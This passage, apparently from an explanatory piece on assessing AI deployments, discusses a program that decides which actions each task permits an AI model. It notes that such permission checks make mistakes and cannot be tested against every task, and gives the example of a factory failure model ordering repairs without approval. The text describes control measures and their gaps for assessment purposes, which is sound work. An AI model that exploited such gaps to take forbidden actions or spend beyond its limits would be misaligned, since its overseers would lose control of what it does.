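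That program is the least certain part of the draft. Someone has to decide what each task permits, and the prototypes that do this automatically still make mistakes. An assessor could confirm that the program exists and test it with some forbidden actions, but couldn't test every task an employee might think of.

The answers can change while the model stays the same. If the factory later let its failure model order repairs without approval, its answer to the last question would become yes, and its engineers would have to decide which repairs the model may order and how much it may spend.
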